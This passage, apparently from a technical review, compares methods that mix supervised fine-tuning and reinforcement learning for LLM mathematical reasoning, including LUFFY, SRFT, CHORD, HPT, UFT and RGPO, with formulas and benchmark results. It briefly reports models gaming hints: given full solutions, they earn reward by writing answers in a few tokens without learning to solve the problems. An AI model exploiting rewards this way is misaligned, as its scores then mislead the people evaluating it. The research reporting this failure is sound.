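For a token of probability 0.01, shaping raises the weight from 0.01 to 0.001/0.0121, or about 0.083. For a token of probability 0.9, it lowers the weight from 0.9 to 0.09. The push on a token's logit also includes the factor $1-p$, as it does in SFT, so the more probable token got about nine times the push of the less probable one before shaping, and shaping reverses that ratio.

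This matters when a solution depends on a step the model seldom takes. In the divisibility problem from the previous section, the key step is to ask whether $n^3+100$ is close to a multiple of $n+10$. Suppose the model gives the first word of that question a probability of 0.01. A group of seven rollouts will then contain no attempt at the step 93 percent of the time, so reinforcement learning can rarely reward it. The demonstration contains the step, but with a weight of 0.01 the model would hardly learn from it. The model may well find the rest easy once it has written the first word.

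The function depends only on the token's probability. DeepSeek-R1's habit of opening with "Okay" may be just as improbable under the model as the key step, and it would get the same boost. Shaping also does little for extremely rare tokens, since the weight at a probability of 0.001 is still only about 0.01.

Yan and colleagues tested the shaping function with and without demonstrations, using the same base model and six benchmarks. Reinforcement learning alone averaged 45.5 percent. Adding a demonstration to the group without shaping lowered the average slightly, to 44.4 percent, while adding both raised it to 47.8 percent. Applying the shaping function to ordinary reinforcement learning, without demonstrations, lowered the average to 42.0 percent. The benefit of shaping therefore seems to depend on having outside text to learn from.

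Removing GRPO's limit on the size of each step raised the average again, from 47.8 to 50.1. LUFFY reached that limit more often than ordinary reinforcement learning, perhaps because demonstrations require larger changes to the model. Without demonstrations or shaping, removing the limit lowered the average by 0.6 points.

The constant $c$ also matters. Yan and colleagues tried five values from 0.05 to 0.5 and got the best result at 0.1, with clearly worse results on either side. Another team, reproducing LUFFY in *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026), tried 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2 and also chose 0.1. However, single runs can vary by more than some of these gains. Limozin, Durech and colleagues trained their own version of LUFFY in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026), and it averaged 46.3 percent, compared with 50.1 percent for the original.

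Yan and colleagues also prove that if the importance weights stay within fixed bounds, the smallest expected squared length of the gradient during training shrinks towards zero at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of steps. This convergence doesn't guarantee a good policy, and the theorem covers the version without shaping, which did worse than plain reinforcement learning.

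LUFFY needs a demonstration for every training prompt, about 45,000 in this case. The extra computation is modest because each demonstration replaces a rollout that the model would otherwise generate. Training took 77 hours on eight GPUs, compared with 24 hours for SFT alone and 133 for reinforcement learning with an added SFT loss.

The method works poorly when the model knows too little. Yan and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-8B kept improving with LUFFY on a set of harder problems where the reward for ordinary reinforcement learning fell to zero. On the full dataset, however, Limozin and colleagues found that LUFFY's reward for the same model stayed nearly flat for 500 steps. They attribute this to the rollouts, which carry almost no signal early in training and dilute the demonstrations. The low learning rate may be another reason. Yan and colleagues used one millionth for LUFFY and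 fifty times that for SFT, so a model that has to learn most of its mathematics from the demonstrations would presumably learn it slowly.

### SRFT: four losses and two entropy weights

SRFT, short for supervised reinforcement fine-tuning, uses each demonstration twice. Fu and colleagues kept LUFFY's idea of putting it in the rollout group, left out the shaping function and added an ordinary SFT loss. Two further terms cover the model's own responses:

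1. An SFT loss on the demonstration, with weight $w_{\text{SFT}}$.
2. A reinforcement-learning loss on the demonstration, using its advantage within the group and the importance weight $p$.
3. A loss that raises the probability of the model's correct responses, with weight $w_{\text{RL}}$.
4. A loss that lowers the probability of its incorrect responses, with weight 1.

In symbols, with $\hat{A}$ for the demonstration's advantage, $y^+$ for a correct rollout and $y^-$ for an incorrect one, the total is

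$$\mathcal{L} = w_{\text{SFT}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[p\,\hat{A}\big] + w_{\text{RL}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)\big]$$

The two weights depend on the policy's current entropy $H$:

$$w_{\text{SFT}} = 0.5\,e^{-H}, \qquad w_{\text{RL}} = 0.1\,e^{H}$$

Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about its next token, not whether the token is correct. When entropy is high, SRFT gives less weight to the demonstration and more to the model's own successful attempts. When entropy is low, it does the reverse, because reinforcing those attempts would make the model's already predictable output even more predictable.

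Fu and colleagues chose entropy as the signal after trying the two stages in both orders. Reinforcement learning alone reached an average of 49.4 percent on five mathematics benchmarks. When they then ran SFT on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, entropy rose sharply and the average fell to 37.4 percent. Adding a KL penalty during SFT raised it only to 38.3 percent. They also compared token probabilities before and after training, and found that SFT changed them throughout a response, while reinforcement learning changed them for only a small share of tokens.

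The SFT term has roughly the same effect as LUFFY's shaping function, because it supplies almost all the weight on rare tokens. Suppose entropy is 0.2 and all the rollouts fail, so that the demonstration's advantage is about 2.7 (SRFT does divide by the spread of the rewards). If both demonstration losses average over tokens in the same way, a token of probability 0.01 gets a weight of 0.41 from the SFT term and 0.03 from the reinforcement-learning term. For a token of probability 0.9, the weights are 0.41 and 2.4.

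To test the entropy weights, Fu and colleagues replaced each in turn with a constant 1. The average fell from 59.1 to 55.1 percent with $w_{\text{SFT}}$ fixed at 1, and to 56.2 percent with $w_{\text{RL}}$ fixed at 1. They conclude that adapting the weights to entropy helps, but the experiment doesn't quite show that, because it also made both weights much larger. Entropy in their training plot runs from 0 to about 0.5, and over that range $w_{\text{SFT}}$ only moves between 0.5 and 0.3, and $w_{\text{RL}}$ between 0.1 and 0.16. A value of 1 is two to three times larger than the usual $w_{\text{SFT}}$ and six to ten times larger than the usual $w_{\text{RL}}$. Constants of 0.4 for $w_{\text{SFT}}$ and 0.13 for $w_{\text{RL}}$ might have worked just as well as the entropy formulas, but the paper doesn't include that comparison.

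Like LUFFY, SRFT needs a demonstration for every prompt, and it uses the same 46,000 DeepSeek-R1 solutions. It probably takes little more compute than LUFFY, since both demonstration losses can use the same pass through the network. Fu and colleagues say the method assumes high-quality demonstrations. The SFT term is the obvious weak point because it would train the model to imitate flawed solutions too, while the reinforcement-learning term at least depends on the verifier's reward.

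### CHORD: a declining weight and a token weight

Zhang and colleagues returned to the weighted sum and looked for better ways to set the weight, $\mu$. Their framework, CHORD, has two controls. The first is a schedule that lowers $\mu$ from 0.9 to 0.05 and then holds it there. The decline took 200 steps in the comparison with fixed weights, although the paper's list of settings gives 30. The model learns mainly from the demonstrations at first and from its own rollouts later, so it isn't trained toward two conflicting styles throughout. The decline also limits overfitting to a small set of demonstrations.

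The schedule beat every fixed weight, but it had two drawbacks. Reward still dropped at the start, while the model was adjusting to DeepSeek-R1's style, and the model then adopted that style almost completely. Its mathematics responses averaged 6,081 tokens, close to the demonstrations' 6,132, compared with 1,423 for reinforcement learning alone.

The second control therefore works on individual tokens. It multiplies each token's SFT loss by

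$$\phi(p) = p\,(1-p)$$

This weight peaks at 0.25 when the model gives the demonstrated token a probability of one half. It is close to zero for very improbable tokens, which could disrupt the model's existing behavior, and for very probable ones, which would make the model overconfident. Zhang and colleagues had observed both problems. Adding demonstrations without a token weight sharply increased entropy, and weighting tokens by $p$ made it collapse, as Yan and colleagues had also found.

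The methods disagree most about rare tokens. The table shows the weight each one puts on the gradient of a demonstrated token's log-probability, before multiplying by the advantage or by $\mu$:

| Model's probability for the token | SFT | Importance weight $p$ | LUFFY's shaping | CHORD's token weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.083 | 0.010 |
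| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.083 | 0.010 |

LUFFY gives a token with a probability of 0.01 about eight times the weight that CHORD does. Yan and colleagues regard such tokens as the steps the model most needs to learn, while Zhang and colleagues consider them the most likely to do damage. The difference is probably partly because LUFFY's main experiments used a base model, while CHORD's used instruction-tuned models, which had more existing abilities that training could damage.

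With the token weight, a constant $\mu$ of 0.1 worked better than reinforcement learning alone, although the same constant had hurt performance without the weight. Mathematics responses averaged 2,444 tokens, so the model picked up only part of DeepSeek-R1's wordiness. But the token weight also shrinks the whole SFT term. Because $\phi$ never exceeds 0.25, no token's effective weight is above 0.025, close to the fixed weight of 0.02 that had done little harm. Some of the gain in stability may come from this reduction rather than from the choice of tokens.

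Comparing formulas gives better evidence that the choice of tokens matters. On a benchmark of calls to software tools, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 77.1 percent with reinforcement learning alone and 78.5 with $p(1-p)$. Training only on the 5 percent of demonstrated tokens where the model's entropy was highest gave 77.8. A formula that favors improbable tokens, $(1-p)^\gamma$, gave only 73.4. On the AMC, an American mathematics competition, $(1-p)^\gamma$ cut accuracy from 55.0 to 34.4 percent, while $p(1-p)$ raised it to 59.7. However, $(1-p)^\gamma$ gives almost full weight to a token of probability 0.01. LUFFY's shaping is much milder, so this result isn't direct evidence against it.

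Choosing tokens by entropy did about as well as choosing them by $p(1-p)$, and it did better on one mathematics benchmark, AIME 2024 (17.2 percent, against 14.0). A plausible reason is that entropy distinguishes two cases in which $p(1-p)$ is the same. A demonstrated token can have a probability of 0.01 because the model gives nearly all the probability to a different token, or because it spreads the probability evenly over a hundred tokens. Learning the demonstrated token is much less likely to disrupt the model's existing behavior in the second case.

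CHORD's main practical advantage is that demonstrations and reinforcement-learning prompts can come from different problems. For mathematics, Zhang and colleagues used 5,000 demonstrations and 20,000 other problems for rollouts. The demonstrations add a lot of text to each update. Each batch held 64 demonstrations, totaling about 390,000 tokens, and eight rollouts for each of 32 prompts, totaling about 170,000 tokens at the start of training. However, the model only has to read the demonstrations, which is faster than generating the same amount of text.

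On the tool benchmark, CHORD needed only 500 demonstrations, while LUFFY and SRFT needed one for each of the 5,000 prompts. LUFFY and SRFT still scored lower than reinforcement learning alone, at 76.1 and 73.6 percent respectively. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the difference in style between DeepSeek-R1 and an instruction-tuned model. The type of task probably contributes too, because tool calls reward short answers, and LUFFY did improve an instruction-tuned model in Yan and colleagues' own mathematics tests.

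CHORD is known to be hard to tune. Zhang and colleagues tried replacing the schedule for $\mu$ with a rule that sets the weight to a threshold minus the average reward, or to zero if the result is negative. At an average reward of 0.6, a threshold of 0.5 switches the demonstrations off, while a threshold of 0.7 gives them a weight of 0.1. The model scored 78.1 percent on the tool benchmark with the 0.5 threshold. With the 0.7 threshold it scored 75.6 percent, which is worse than using no demonstrations. Other methods make a similar choice separately for each problem.

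The source of the demonstrations also affected the scores. When Zhang and colleagues replaced DeepSeek-R1 with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a weaker model whose style is closer to Llama's, the version with the declining $\mu$ improved from 77.6 to 78.1 percent, and ordinary SFT-then-RL improved from 76.1 to 77.7. With the token weight, the score hardly changed (78.5 and 78.3), as one would expect if the weight already suppresses the parts of a demonstration least like the model's own output.

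That could be a disadvantage with human demonstrations, which tend to be less probable under a model than other models' text. CHORD's token weight would filter out much of what distinguishes them from model text, including any unusual step that a mathematician took and the model would not. LUFFY would keep more of these improbable tokens, along with more of the writer's quirks. None of the three papers tested either method on text written by people. Mixing may also not be worth the trouble for mathematics, where Limozin and colleagues found that a correctly implemented SFT-then-RL pipeline outperformed LUFFY and SRFT.

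## Using demonstrations only where the model fails

LUFFY and SRFT need a demonstration for every prompt, even those the model always answers correctly. A demonstration should help most when every rollout is wrong, because GRPO then provides no learning signal. Some methods switch from reinforcement learning to SFT on these prompts only. Others show the model the beginning of a demonstration and let it finish, so that some of its rollouts succeed.

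### Choosing the training signal for each problem

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning What Reinforcement Learning Can't*, first checked whether SFT helps on problems where reinforcement learning stops making progress. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with each method for 120 steps, using DeepSeek-R1's solutions as the demonstrations for SFT. They tested both copies on 1,000 questions, sorted by how many of eight attempts the original model had got right. SFT did better on questions with no correct attempts, and reinforcement learning did better on those with three or more. SFT also made the model fail some questions it had previously answered correctly.

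Their method, ReLIFT, therefore keeps SFT for the failures:

1. Sample a group of rollouts for each problem and update the model with GRPO.
2. If every rollout on a problem fails, put the problem and a correct demonstration into a buffer.
3. When the buffer holds enough examples for a batch, take one SFT step on them and return to reinforcement learning.

Hybrid post-training (HPT), also known as UPT, makes the choice immediately. Lv, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training*, compare the share of correct rollouts, $P$, with a threshold $\gamma$:

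$$\mathcal{L} = \begin{cases}\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} & \text{if } P \le \gamma\\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}} & \text{if } P > \gamma\end{cases}$$

They set $\gamma$ to 0 for Qwen models and 2/8 for Llama. Their experiments follow LUFFY's closely, so DeepSeek-R1 presumably wrote these demonstrations too.

*SuperRL* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses SFT if no rollout earns a reward and reinforcement learning otherwise. When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, this is the same as HPT with $\gamma = 0$. The rules differ if the reward covers anything besides correctness. If a wrong answer in the right format earned 0.1, SuperRL would switch to reinforcement learning, while HPT would stay with SFT.

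Suppose a batch contains four problems with eight rollouts each:

| Correct rollouts | ReLIFT | HPT, γ = 0 | HPT, γ = 2/8 | SuperRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | demonstration goes into the buffer | SFT | SFT | SFT |
| 1 of 8 | GRPO | GRPO | SFT | GRPO |
| 5 of 8 | GRPO | GRPO | GRPO | GRPO |
| 8 of 8 | GRPO, zero advantages | GRPO, zero advantages | GRPO, zero advantages | GRPO, zero advantages |

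If all batches looked like this and the buffer held 64 examples, ReLIFT would take an SFT step once every 256 problems. By then the model might have learned to solve some of the problems in the buffer. HPT with the higher threshold discards the only correct rollout on the second problem, which GRPO would have given an advantage of +2.65.

No rule uses the demonstration for the last problem. That makes sense if accuracy is the only goal, but it is a serious limitation if the demonstrations are also meant to teach style. For example, a model that passes every test by rewriting the whole function would never train on the human's one-line patch to the faulty loop.

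### Evidence for targeting failures

The choice of problems seems to matter. Ma and colleagues tried filling ReLIFT's buffer with problems the model could sometimes solve and, separately, running SFT at fixed intervals with the same number of demonstrations. Both versions were less accurate and gave longer responses than standard ReLIFT. Alternating SFT and reinforcement learning on every batch made training collapse. ReLIFT used about 8,600 demonstrations, compared with 46,000 for LUFFY, which would matter a lot if people had to write them. Ma and colleagues suggest collecting human solutions during training but did not test this.

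How much a model needs demonstrations depends heavily on the data. SuperRL made 728 SFT updates on OpenR1, a collection of harder mathematics problems with DeepSeek-R1's solutions, but only 19 on the easier GSM8K, whose solutions people wrote. With so few updates, the GSM8K results provide little evidence about learning from human text. In HPT, the share of SFT started high and then settled at a low level. The smaller of two Qwen models relied on SFT for longer.

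Lv and colleagues also tested whether failed problems need a gentler loss than SFT. Replacing SFT with LUFFY's reinforcement-learning loss on the demonstrations lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 41.9 to 38.1 percent, while mixing the two losses gave 40.3 percent. A likely reason is that SFT updates the model most strongly on improbable tokens, which are more likely to contain what the model needs to learn when it always fails a problem.

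The paper offers a theoretical argument for combining the signals as well. It starts from an objective that rewards correct answers and penalizes distance from the writer of the demonstrations, $\pi_\beta$:

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[v(x,y)] - \mu\,\text{KL}\big(\pi_\beta \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big)$$

The gradient of this objective is the policy gradient plus $\mu$ times the SFT gradient, so the two methods can optimize a single objective. But $\mu$ is constant here, so the derivation does not show when to switch between them, and the threshold rule comes from experience.

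### Setting the threshold

A higher threshold gives the model more SFT on demonstrations, but it can also interrupt useful reinforcement learning. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, HPT averaged 41.9 percent at $\gamma = 0$, 38.7 at 1/8 and 39.0 at 2/8. According to the paper's text, a single correct rollout is enough to stay with reinforcement learning at 1/8, which would make that setting identical to 0. The paper's formula is probably correct instead, since the higher thresholds led to more SFT. Comparing thresholds on Llama, for which Lv and colleagues used 2/8, would be more informative because a weaker model has more to gain from extra SFT.

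Eight rollouts give only a rough estimate of what a model can do. A model that solves a problem 10 percent of the time will fail all eight attempts in 43 percent of groups. At a threshold of 2/8, HPT would use SFT on a problem with a 40 percent success rate about a third of the time. Sampling more rollouts would make the choice more reliable, but would add to the part of training that already takes the most compute.

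With a threshold of zero, one lucky guess in eight is enough to end SFT, which can be too early. On HiTab, a set of questions about complex tables, SuperRL reached 18.5 percent, compared with 30.0 for reinforcement learning alone and 38.6 for SFT-then-RL. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the reasoning in the demonstrations. Liu, Li and colleagues think SuperRL moved to reinforcement learning after a single success, before the model had learned a reliable way to read tables.

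SuperRL also did worse than reinforcement learning alone when trained on LIMO, a set of 817 difficult problems with solutions that Liu, Li and colleagues describe as expert-annotated. It answered 37.0 percent of LIMO's test questions correctly, compared with 44.1 percent for reinforcement learning alone, although its average score during training was higher (0.69 against 0.50). This would be consistent with SuperRL memorizing a small set of solutions. Liu, Li and colleagues did not vary the threshold, so neither failure shows that a higher one would have worked.

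### Giving the model a head start

Showing the model part of a solution keeps reinforcement learning going on problems it would otherwise always fail. Take the divisibility problem again, and suppose that a solution needs three steps, each of which the model gets right one time in ten. It then solves the whole problem once in 1,000 attempts. Giving it the first steps changes the odds as follows:

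| Steps shown | Chance that one rollout succeeds | Chance of at least one success in eight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 1 | 1% | 7.7% |
| 2 | 10% | 57% |

Without help, the model would need about 125 groups of eight attempts to find one success, but if shown two steps, it would usually find one within two groups.

The chance that a group contains a success depends on how many rollouts get the prefix, the opening part of the demonstration. *Blending Supervised and Reinforcement Fine-Tuning with Prefix Sampling* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents Prefix-RFT, which gives the prefix to only one of the eight rollouts. With two steps shown, the group would contain a success about 11 percent of the time, much less than the 57 percent when all eight get the prefix, but the other seven rollouts give the model practice without help.

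Prefix-RFT chooses the prefix length at random between a lower and an upper limit. The lower limit falls from 95 percent of the demonstration to 5 percent over 500 steps, along a cosine curve, while the upper limit stays fixed, apparently at 95 percent. The model therefore begins with almost the whole solution, and the average prefix still covers about 72 percent of the demonstration halfway through training and about half at the end. Sampling from the full range throughout training gave worse results on every benchmark.

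The prefix and the model's continuation form one rollout with one advantage. If only this rollout succeeds, its advantage is +0.875, the same as for a demonstration in LUFFY. All tokens in the continuation receive the ordinary reinforcement-learning update. In the prefix, only the 20 percent of tokens where the model's entropy is highest receive it. The prefix has no separate SFT loss.

This restriction on the prefix had a large effect. Updating 80 percent of the prefix tokens made the model quickly copy the length of DeepSeek-R1's solutions without a matching gain in accuracy. Updating a random 20 percent only delayed this problem, and updating the tokens with the lowest entropy made accuracy worse. High-entropy tokens had also worked well in the CHORD experiments.

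Training can also discourage a correct prefix, because the prefix shares the rollout's advantage. If two of the seven ordinary rollouts succeed and the rollout with the prefix fails, its advantage is −0.25. The update then lowers the probability of the selected prefix tokens, even if the mistake came later, in the model's own text.

### UFT: imitation for the hint, reinforcement for the rest

Unified fine-tuning (UFT), from Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2025), in *UFT*, uses SFT on the prefix and reinforcement learning on the continuation. Writing $\ell$ for the length of the hint, its objective is

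$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{UFT}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathcal{J}_{\text{GRPO}}(y_{>\ell}) + \beta\sum_{t\le\ell}\log\pi_\theta(y^*_t\mid x,y^*_{<t})\Big], \qquad \beta = 0.001$$

where $\mathcal{J}_{\text{GRPO}}$ includes a KL penalty with the same coefficient. A failed continuation cannot lower the probability of the hint, because the hint has its own loss.

All four rollouts on a problem start from the same hint, which contains up to five sentences of the solution. The number of sentences is drawn from a binomial distribution whose success probability $p$ falls from 0.95 to 0.05 over the first 300 steps. With a maximum of five sentences, the average hint is 4.75 sentences long at the start and 2.5 halfway through this decline. By step 300, 77 percent of problems have no hint, and the last 200 steps use none. The gradual decline avoids the sudden drops in reward that occur when a schedule removes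 a whole sentence from every hint at once.

UFT is one of the few methods of this kind tested with solutions that its developers call human-annotated. The tests covered competition mathematics, arithmetic puzzles and logic puzzles. Hints helped most when the model was weak. Qwen2.5-0.5B averaged 9.5 percent with UFT and 3.3 percent with reinforcement learning alone, while the 3-billion-parameter version scored slightly lower with UFT (30.9 percent) than with reinforcement learning alone (32.2 percent).

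Training with hints but without the SFT term did worse than SFT-then-RL, and for Llama-3.2-1B it did worse than SFT alone. Easier exploration was evidently not enough for a model that lacked the necessary knowledge.

Huang and colleagues found UFT unstable in preliminary trials and attribute this to the SFT loss on the hint. The length of their demonstrations may explain why their results differ from the UFT paper's. UFT sums the SFT loss over the hint but averages the reinforcement-learning term over the continuation, so a hint of several thousand tokens from DeepSeek-R1 would weigh far more than a few sentences from a textbook solution.

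### An exponential gap, with conditions

UFT comes with a proof that hints can reduce the amount of exploration from exponential to polynomial in the length of the reasoning. The proof treats problem-solving as a tree. At each of $H$ steps the model chooses among $B$ continuations, and it receives its reward only at the end. For any reinforcement-learning algorithm without hints, there is a problem on which it must explore at least

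$$\frac{B^H}{4}$$

complete solutions to reach a 50 percent success rate. With $K$ correct solutions, the bound is $B^H/(4K)$. The corresponding upper bound for UFT, if $\beta$ is small enough, is of order

$$\frac{B\,H^5(\log B)^2}{\Delta^2}$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in reward between a correct solution and the next best outcome (0.9 in the experiments).

With ten choices at each of 20 steps, the first formula gives 25 billion billion solutions, and the second gives about 200 million times an unknown constant. The intuition is that a model starting one step from the end has only ten options to try. Once it has learned the last step, it can practice the last two, and so on back to the first step.

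The lower bound describes the worst case, in which nothing distinguishes the right path until the model has tried enough of the alternatives. A pretrained language model already gives some paths much higher probability than others, and often gets partway by itself. The comparison also gives UFT a correct path that the other algorithm has to find. SFT could copy that path, so the theorem doesn't establish an advantage over SFT or SFT-then-RL. The theorem also doesn't cover new problems, where the model would have to apply what it learned without a solution to follow.

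### Adjusting the hint to each problem

UFT and Prefix-RFT shorten their prefixes on a fixed schedule, so an easy problem gets as much help as a hard one. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (RGPO; Phan, Hegde and colleagues, October 2026) instead adjusts the hint according to the model's results on each problem. RGPO divides the reference solution into $N$ parts of roughly equal length and trains for $N+1$ epochs, beginning without hints. If the model fails a problem in one epoch, the next epoch reveals one more part. If it succeeds at least once, the next epoch removes a part.

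RGPO applies reinforcement learning only to rollouts generated without hints. It also samples solutions with a hint in the prompt, and keeps one only if it earns a higher reward than every rollout without hints. The model then trains on that solution with SFT, with the hint removed from the prompt. The model therefore writes its own demonstrations, as in ReGFT, which used hints of fixed length.

In the three-step example, four ordinary rollouts and four with two steps shown would include at least one success 35 percent of the time. With four ordinary rollouts, hints tend to shrink once the model solves a problem unaided more than about 16 percent of the time.

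Phan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B for three epochs on 27,000 mathematics problems. RGPO averaged 26.8 percent accuracy on four benchmarks, compared with 19.7 for GRPO and 18.6 for LUFFY. Four other methods that use hints or partial solutions scored between 19.5 and 21.8. Most of RGPO's lead over the best of these four came from MATH-500 and Minerva, and its lead on AIME was only 0.2 points. The methods differ in several ways, so the scores don't isolate the benefit of adjusting the hint.

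A simulation in the same paper separates the effects of the method's parts more clearly. It used artificial problems with reference solutions that were systematically wrong about three of eight kinds of difficult decision. GRPO solved none of the hard test problems, SFT on the references together with reinforcement learning solved 12.8 percent, and RGPO solved 99.5 percent. Without the rule that a hinted solution must beat the ordinary ones, RGPO did about as badly as training on the references. With the rule, RGPO accepted only about seven hinted solutions per run, but these were enough to get learning started because the same decisions recurred across problems.

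Real problems don't share difficult steps as neatly. With three epochs, RGPO also uses only two hint lengths, half of the reference solution and the full solution. A model given the full solution can take the rationalization shortcut that Mendes and colleagues tried to prevent, and RGPO would accept the response because its verifier checks only the result.

### Learning to finish but not to start

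A model can get better at using hints without getting better at solving problems. When Phan and colleagues always gave a model the full solution, it soon earned high rewards by writing the answer in a few tokens, but it did poorly without the hint. In their simulation, accuracy fell to 1 percent, which is chance level, when they removed the hints. UFT reduces this risk by ending training with 200 steps without hints, and Prefix-RFT does so by leaving most rollouts without a prefix.

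Practice without hints may not be enough if the model would never write the prefix itself. In the three-step example, suppose training with two steps shown makes the model always get the third right. Its chance of solving the problem unaided then rises from 1 in 1,000 to only 1 in 100, because it still has to find the first two steps. If those steps include an identity with an unexplained 900, reinforcement learning on the continuation teaches the model to use the 900 but not to come up with it.

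Training on the prefix can close this gap, but each method may miss the step the model needs to learn. UFT imitates the whole hint, including leaps that a human writer didn't explain. Prefix-RFT skips tokens where the model is confident, even if the model is wrong. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their 20 percent limit may depend on the model being reasonably capable, and they raised it to 50 percent for Llama.

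On 256 training problems that an earlier reinforcement-learning run had struggled with, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 14 percent at least once in 16 attempts after reinforcement learning and 85 percent after SFT. Prefix-RFT scored between the two. Some of SFT's lead may be memorization, since the model had trained on solutions to those same problems. The solutions came from a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, so the experiment doesn't show how well Prefix-RFT would work with prefixes written by people.

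## Accuracy under pure and combined training

Papers that propose a mixed-policy method usually report that it outperforms SFT alone, reinforcement learning (RL) alone, and SFT followed by RL. In April 2026, Limozin and colleagues showed that software bugs had weakened the SFT baseline in several of these comparisons. Once they fixed the bugs, the ordinary SFT-then-RL pipeline outperformed the mixed-policy methods on mathematics.

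### Memorization and generalization

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) state an influential position in their title, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They trained models on tasks with explicit rules, then changed the rules for the test. In one task, a card game, the model had to combine four numbers to make 24. A model that had learned to count jacks, queens and kings as 10 might have to count them as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Models trained with reinforcement learning adapted to new rules much better than those trained with SFT. In reviewing this literature, *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) notes that SFT was still useful for establishing the output format and some initial behavior.

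Later experiments make the contrast look less general. Ding and colleagues fine-tuned the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 889,000 mathematics solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and tested it on two science benchmarks. SFT alone raised accuracy by 10 points on ARC-Challenge, to above 90 percent, and by 30 points on GPQA Diamond, to 57 percent. Reinforcement learning then added little. Ding and colleagues think earlier studies found more harm from SFT because they started from instruction-tuned models.

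Limozin and colleagues also started from a base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but used only 46,000 DeepSeek-R1 solutions for SFT. After SFT, the model scored 24.6 percent on GPQA Diamond, about the same as guessing among four options. Reinforcement learning on the same mathematics problems raised the score to 40.6 percent. This result fits Chu and colleagues' account, so the benefit of reinforcement learning outside the training subject may depend on how much SFT the model has had and how varied the demonstrations were.

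### New answers or more reliable ones

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable at problems it could already solve. The models trained with reinforcement learning did much better than their base models with one attempt per problem, but the base models often caught up when given many attempts.

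In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) checked which individual questions models became able or unable to solve after reinforcement learning. On a set of graph-coloring puzzles, training raised accuracy with one attempt from 12 to 96 percent, but with 2,048 attempts the model solved every puzzle both before and after training. Across all their benchmarks, a later version of the same 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 48 questions that its starting model had never solved and failed to solve 175 that the starting model had. Both solved another 2,388. A 14-billion-parameter model gained only 16 questions and lost only 23.

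These counts may include lucky guesses, since many verifiers check only the final answer and thousands of attempts give a model many chances to reach it by luck. The smaller model had already been trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, so its results reflect reinforcement learning after SFT.

In a separate experiment, Wu, Xuan and colleagues directly compared SFT with reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with either SFT or DAPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, on DeepMath-103K, a collection of problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1. The table gives the percentage of questions each model solved at least once in 256 attempts.

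| Benchmark | Before training | SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 50.0 | 63.3 | 56.7 |
| AMC 2023 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 92.5 |
| MATH-500 | 96.4 | 99.0 | 95.2 |
| Minerva | 63.2 | 66.9 | 55.2 |
| OlympiadBench | 78.2 | 81.8 | 72.9 |

With a single attempt at Minerva, the order reverses, with reinforcement learning scoring 40.8 percent and SFT 36.0. Matsutani and colleagues put the same contrast into the title of a 2026 paper, *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*. The contrast isn't very surprising, because SFT trained the model on a stronger model's solutions, while reinforcement learning only graded the model's own.

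However, reinforcement learning can extend what a model can do if the model already succeeds occasionally. Qu tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, so 12345 becomes 23451. The other adds 3 to the first digit, so 12345 becomes 42345. After SFT on synthetic examples of each operation, three small models performed either one almost perfectly, but none solved any of 150 problems that required chaining two to four operations, even with 64 attempts each.

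For Qwen3-1.7B, reinforcement learning from this checkpoint produced no improvement. After SFT on a further 100 examples of chained operations, the model solved 6.4 percent of the problems on the first attempt, and reinforcement learning raised this to 45.2 percent. The share it could solve within 64 attempts also rose, from 18 to 48 percent, so the training expanded the set of problems the model could solve as well as making its existing successes more reliable. Gemma-3-1B reached 47.6 percent without any chained examples. Before reinforcement learning, according to its logs, it could solve 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, which was apparently enough for reinforcement learning to work.

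SFT can also determine which methods are available to a model during reinforcement learning. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to do arithmetic with relabeled numbers. The model had to find the result of a series of steps in some problems and the starting number in others. The synthetic demonstrations worked either forward from the start or backward from the result. During reinforcement learning on longer problems, models that had seen only one method leveled off at about 60 percent accuracy (forward) or 50 percent (backward). A model that had seen both, assigned at random, reached at least 95 percent because it learned which method suited which problem. No model invented a method absent from its demonstrations.

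Training on demonstrations does not always widen the range of problems a model can solve. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) compared SFT on ground-truth solutions, reinforcement learning, and the two in sequence. It started from checkpoints saved partway through pre-training and trained each version until it stopped improving. According to Qu's review, reinforcement learning without SFT improved accuracy whether the model had one attempt or many, while using the two in sequence mainly concentrated the model's output on fewer answers.

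### Two bugs in the SFT baselines

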